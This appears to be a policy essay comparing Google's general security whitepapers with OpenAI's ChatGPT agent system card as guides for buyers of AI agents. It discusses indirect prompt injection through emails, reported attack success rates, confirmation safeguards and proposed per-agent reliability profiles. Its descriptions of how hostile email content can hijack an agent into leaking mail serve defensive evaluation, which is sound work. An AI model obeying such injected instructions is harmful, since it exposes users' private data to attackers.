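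Tools may also make a model more useful to a malicious user. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent without its usual refusals and compared it with o3, an earlier model in the same family. The two performed about equally on tasks where searching many sources helped little. On ten very hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison. The agent's model was also newer than o3, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, a document about o3 alone would not have shown the improvement.

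Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a shared model family gave agents the same main risks, then three reports could also, implausibly, cover almost the whole industry, from browsers to tools that businesses use to build their own agents. A defender of substitution could fairly reply that Google's agents share defenses as well as models, but that reply relies on the part of the argument that Gemini Enterprise contradicts.

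Google's agents clearly face the same type of attack. Any agent that reads text from strangers is exposed to indirect prompt injection, and one document can explain this for every product. But customers can't learn from it how likely an attack is on the agent they plan to use, or how much harm it would do.

### What a long common report does better

The third claim, that a detailed common account is more informative, is the strongest. Shi and colleagues start from a formal threat model that specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so readers can interpret the success rates. OpenAI gives less of this detail for its injection tests of ChatGPT agent.

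Shi and colleagues also publish their failures, including defenses that looked good until the attacker adapted to them. Other developers can then avoid relying on the same defenses. A company launching a product has less reason to describe defenses that didn't work.

Product cards also contain a lot that a particular reader doesn't need. OpenAI reports tests of hateful content, image input, performance in other languages and bias before it gets to the risks specific to ChatGPT agent, and someone worried about their email could skip most of these tests. OpenAI admits that one of its older tests is "relatively saturated" and no longer provides a useful signal.

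Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, comes close to defending the whitepaper as a guide for buyers. He argues that a published threat model lets buyers judge whether a product meets their security needs "far better than most third party risk management programs", the procedures companies use to vet their suppliers. He may well be right, but he compares threat models with those procedures, not with system cards, and a buyer could use both a threat model and a card.

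The Gemini injection report is better than a typical product card for learning how injections work and how to test a model against them, but worse for finding out what a product does.

### Risks that a security paper leaves out

Even if none of these problems existed and Google's agents had identical defenses and security risks, separate system cards would add information, because an agent's system card covers more than security.

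Díaz and colleagues say little about misuse. They mostly treat the user as the person who needs protection, but users can also ask an agent to do things it shouldn't. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy and 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling. An employer might care about the first figure because an employee could ask the agent to investigate a colleague's private life.

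Díaz and colleagues discuss innocent mistakes, such as an email to the wrong Mike, but they don't measure how often agents make them. OpenAI gives several relevant measurements for ChatGPT agent. Besides the confirmation tests, it used SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 factual questions. The agent answered 7.9% of them incorrectly, compared with 4.6% for o3 with web browsing. OpenAI suspects that errors in its grading explain some of the agent's wrong answers. Even so, a company could decide from these figures to have someone check the agent's facts before it replies to a customer.

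Google covers dangerous capabilities much better, but it does so in its model cards and safety reports rather than its security whitepaper. For the Gemini app, the AI Agent Index relies on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded from those tests that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for autonomy. Using one report for many products is reasonable here, because a model's knowledge of biology or hacking is mostly the same in every product that uses it. But SecureBio's comparison is a reason to repeat at least some of the tests when a product adds powerful tools.

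The decision to release a product also needs an explanation, which a general paper can't provide because it isn't about a particular release. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent includes a public summary of an internal report on the product's biological safeguards. OpenAI says the full report informed its internal safety advisory group's finding that those safeguards were sufficient. The card gives no comparable finding for prompt injection, so it only partly explains the release decision.

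Google also tests its models before releasing them. In April 2025 it told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone "assurance evaluations" before release, though it hadn't yet published the model card. The results may have given Google good reason to release the model, but customers couldn't assess them.

The argument for substitution therefore also depends on the assumption that readers only want to know about attacks, which few people about to give an agent access to their email would accept.

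### Practical objections to product cards

A critic could reject the argument that the whitepapers can substitute for product cards and still think the cards are not worth the effort. Companies have plausible reasons to avoid them.

A system card describes a product at a single moment, but the product can change every week. OpenAI tried to address this in May 2025 with a web page of ongoing safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the page covers made-up facts, harmful content, how well models follow instructions, and attempted jailbreaks. Those results would help someone choosing a chatbot but wouldn't show that an agent had gained permission to delete files.

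The best reply is to update the card when something important changes. *Blueprints of Trust* gives a fictional example in which users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company fixes the problem, assigns it an identification number and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the affected parts. *Blueprints of Trust* also proposes that software generate most of each new version while engineers build the product. This would reduce the work, but someone would still have to decide whether the product was safe enough. A general whitepaper is easier to keep current mainly because it leaves out the details that change.

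Another objection is that details help attackers, which is OpenAI's reason for withholding some of them. OpenAI also says it has listed only some of ChatGPT agent's defenses against prompt injection. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends publishing a system's design, test methods and general hazards, but sharing exact attack prompts and filter settings only with trusted people. It compares this with open-source software, where public code helped people find and fix flaws faster.

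The comparison with open-source software is imperfect because engineers can often fix an ordinary software flaw completely, while an injection may work again after the attacker rewords it. Information about a weakness can therefore remain useful to attackers for longer. Even a list of actions that need no confirmation would help an attacker choose a target, though the attacker can often get that list by opening an account and experimenting. A customer with 300 employees shouldn't have to do the same to find out what its agent will send without confirmation.

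Scores can also mislead. A company can choose easy tests, and a customer can treat a result of 99% as a guarantee. But without scores, customers would have only the company's qualitative claims. It's better to publish the number of cases, the attacker's methods and the worst result along with the average. Hsu and colleagues go further and would withhold their document if an agent failed a critical safety test, however high its average performance.

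Finally, product cards accumulate, and a customer could easily miss the one that matters. On 24 November 2026 the updates section of OpenAI's page of safety documents listed eight titles. Four were addenda or updates, and none named ChatGPT agent or Codex. Writing a separate card for each agent would be impractical at some companies. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. Google would have far fewer cards to write if it limited them to products that read text from strangers and can act on it, since a malicious email can do the most damage there.

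*Blueprints of Trust* also mentions companies' fear of helping competitors and of creating legal evidence against themselves. The concern about competitors is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for confirmation rules, which a competitor can see by using the product. The legal concern is more serious, because a customer who loses money could point to a risk the company had documented. That may explain why companies avoid precise statements about the remaining risk, but it doesn't give customers a reason to be satisfied without them.

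### A company decides whether to give an agent its mail

Suppose a company that rents out holiday cottages receives hundreds of emails a week. It wants an agent to read them, answer routine questions and update bookings. The emails come from strangers, some contain passport details, and a few could contain hidden instructions.

The manager has OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent and everything Google has published about its agents: the whitepaper, SAIF, the Gemini injection report, the posts about Workspace and Gemini, and the documents about its models. This comparison gives Google more documents than OpenAI, but it tests whether general papers can substitute for one product card when other Google publications fill some of their gaps.

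| Question | What the manager can conclude from ChatGPT agent's card | What the manager can conclude from Google's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Which product and configuration? | The agent's main tools and restrictions at launch | Partial descriptions of several products, which the manager must match to the one on sale |
| What can go wrong? | A hijacked agent could leak mail, and the agent could also make mistakes or help with misuse | An email or invitation could hijack Gemini, and agents in general can make mistakes |
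| What did the developer measure? | The model failed a third of the hardest data theft tests without its other defenses, but asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages | Strong attacks often beat older Gemini models, and a newer model did much better, but there's no published rate for the mail product |
| Which safeguards are live? | The agent can't work unattended in a mailbox that is open in its browser; the strength of its monitors is unknown | Gemini in Workspace doesn't load outside images and asks before some actions, but forwarding mail may not be one of them |
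| What risk remained, and why release? | OpenAI explains this for biological weapons but not for stolen mail | Google warns that attacks may succeed, and mainly explains how it handles severe harms |
| What changed after release? | Nothing after July 2025, so the launch restrictions may no longer apply | Google explains how it updates its defenses but not which known attacks it has fixed |

The card rules out a plan the manager might have, letting the agent sort mail overnight in its browser, because watch mode would have prevented this at launch. The card doesn't mention watch mode for mail that the agent reaches through a direct connection, so the manager would have to ask about that. Google's documents instead rule out one kind of attack, the theft of guests' details through outside images in Gemini in Workspace.

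Google's warning about the remaining risk is honest but very general. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* tells customers that "motivated attackers may still succeed" in prompt injection and that Gemini's default safety might not meet their organization's needs. The manager needs to know how often these attacks succeed. If the company receives $n$ malicious emails a year, each succeeds with probability $p$ and the average loss is $L$, then an agent worth $B$ a year is worth using only if

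$$B > n\,p\,L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{B}{nL}$$

Say the agent saves $40,000 of work, the company receives 50 malicious emails and a successful attack costs $20,000. These numbers are invented, but the manager could estimate the real ones. Then $p$ must be below

$$\frac{40{,}000}{50\times 20{,}000}=4\%$$

ChatGPT agent's model failed 33% of OpenAI's hardest data theft tests. If the company's malicious emails were equally difficult, the agent's other defenses would have to stop about 88% of the attacks that got past the model. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure that would show whether they do, and Google doesn't publish one for its mail product. This is the most important number, so the card's advantage is smaller than it might appear from the table.

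The manager can still reduce the loss $L$ by giving the agent less power. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into 12 classes, partly by how easily someone can reverse them. They rate drafts as fully reversible and messages to outsiders as hard to reverse. If the agent could only read mail and write drafts, it might save $25,000 and limit the average loss to $2,000. The acceptable success rate would then rise from 4% to 25%. Reading mail can still do harm, though, and the classification deliberately leaves out data theft. The company would also have to stop the agent from opening web addresses that could carry a guest's details to an attacker.

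For this decision, the card is more useful for planning a small, supervised trial because it describes how one product behaves. Google's documents explain the defenses better and have more recent information about them, but the manager would have to ask Google's sales team about confirmations and test results before making the same decision. A buyer of a newer OpenAI agent might have to ask OpenAI the same questions, since OpenAI has moved much of its testing into cards about models.

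### A common whitepaper with a dated annex

Google wouldn't have to choose between one general paper and a 50-page card for every product. It could explain injections and its shared defenses once, then publish a short annex for each agent. For an imaginary mail agent, the annex might contain:

- the product's name, the version of its model and the date from which the description applies
- the data it can reach, such as the inbox and calendar but not the web
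- the actions it takes without asking, such as adding labels and writing drafts, and those that need approval, such as sending or forwarding mail
- the number of adaptive attacks Google tried, and how many succeeded against the model alone and against the whole product
- the main remaining risk and Google's reason for accepting it
- the important changes and fixes since the last version

This would fit on two pages, and the holiday company could use almost every line. Google could publish the results without revealing the attacks.

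Parts of this arrangement already exist, such as OpenAI's addendum for Operator and Google's separate documentation for Antigravity and Spark. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products serve the same purpose as system cards, covering the data the products use, how they can fail and how customers can control them. Google seems to lack a standard set of facts that the documentation for each of its agents must include.

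Hsu and colleagues, who include members of the industry group MLCommons, have designed a stricter version for banks in a working draft from September 2026. Each agent gets an "Agent Reliability Profile", which makes a limited claim that testers can disprove. The scope of the claim for a deployed agent $D$ is

$$S(D)=(T,\,O,\,A^{+},\,A^{-},\,C)$$

where $T$ is how independently the agent works, $O$ is the setting it is meant for, $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ are the actions it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. The profile adds the evidence for the claim, the tests the agent must pass, and the date or changes that would end the claim's validity. For the holiday company's agent, $A^{+}$ could include drafting a reply and $A^{-}$ could include sending one. If a tester got the agent to send mail, the claim would be false.

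For agents that share a platform, the bank would also publish a "Platform Baseline Profile", which limits what any agent on the platform can do. Each agent's profile would refer to this baseline instead of repeating it. Google could adapt the idea by stating, for example, that no agent on a given platform can send mail outside a company without approval. This promise would be much more useful than the October 2025 statement that security capabilities were "rolling out across Google agents", because a researcher could disprove it with a single email.

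The baseline also deals with a weakness of separate cards. If an attacker beats a defense that ten agents share, the failure might appear in ten separate documents as a small local problem. Under Hsu and colleagues' rules, a failure of the baseline invalidates every profile that depends on it. A company might hesitate to publish such a strict promise, since one researcher could overturn it. Hsu and colleagues also want precise records of which agents depend on which components, so that a minor update doesn't invalidate everything. They distinguish changes that end a claim, such as a new and more dangerous type of action, from changes that require only some new tests or none. A product could therefore change every week without needing a new annex each time.

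An annex should also show where its evidence came from. Hsu and colleagues label each important fact as measured, taken from the agent's settings, taken from a document, vouched for by a named person or missing. They also distinguish between claims that are untested, tested by the company and tested by an independent assessor. With these labels, a customer could see whether "asks before sending" was a test result or an intention.

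The proposal covers banks' own deployments, so it hasn't been tested on documents that Google or OpenAI would publish for all their customers. Hsu and colleagues argue that even a good vendor document isn't enough to determine how safe an agent is in a particular company. *Policy Cards* similarly argues that anyone assessing an agent must also assess the rules that govern it. The holiday company, for example, might give the agent a shared mailbox, connect it to the payment system or let six people approve its messages.

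Those six people may also stop paying attention. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, even when an agent's settings require approval, the company has to check whether staff take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If staff approve everything by reflex, the bank must describe the agent in its profile as more independent than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect action to see whether anyone catches it. The holiday company could insert a draft offering a guest the wrong cottage, and stop the message before it goes out.
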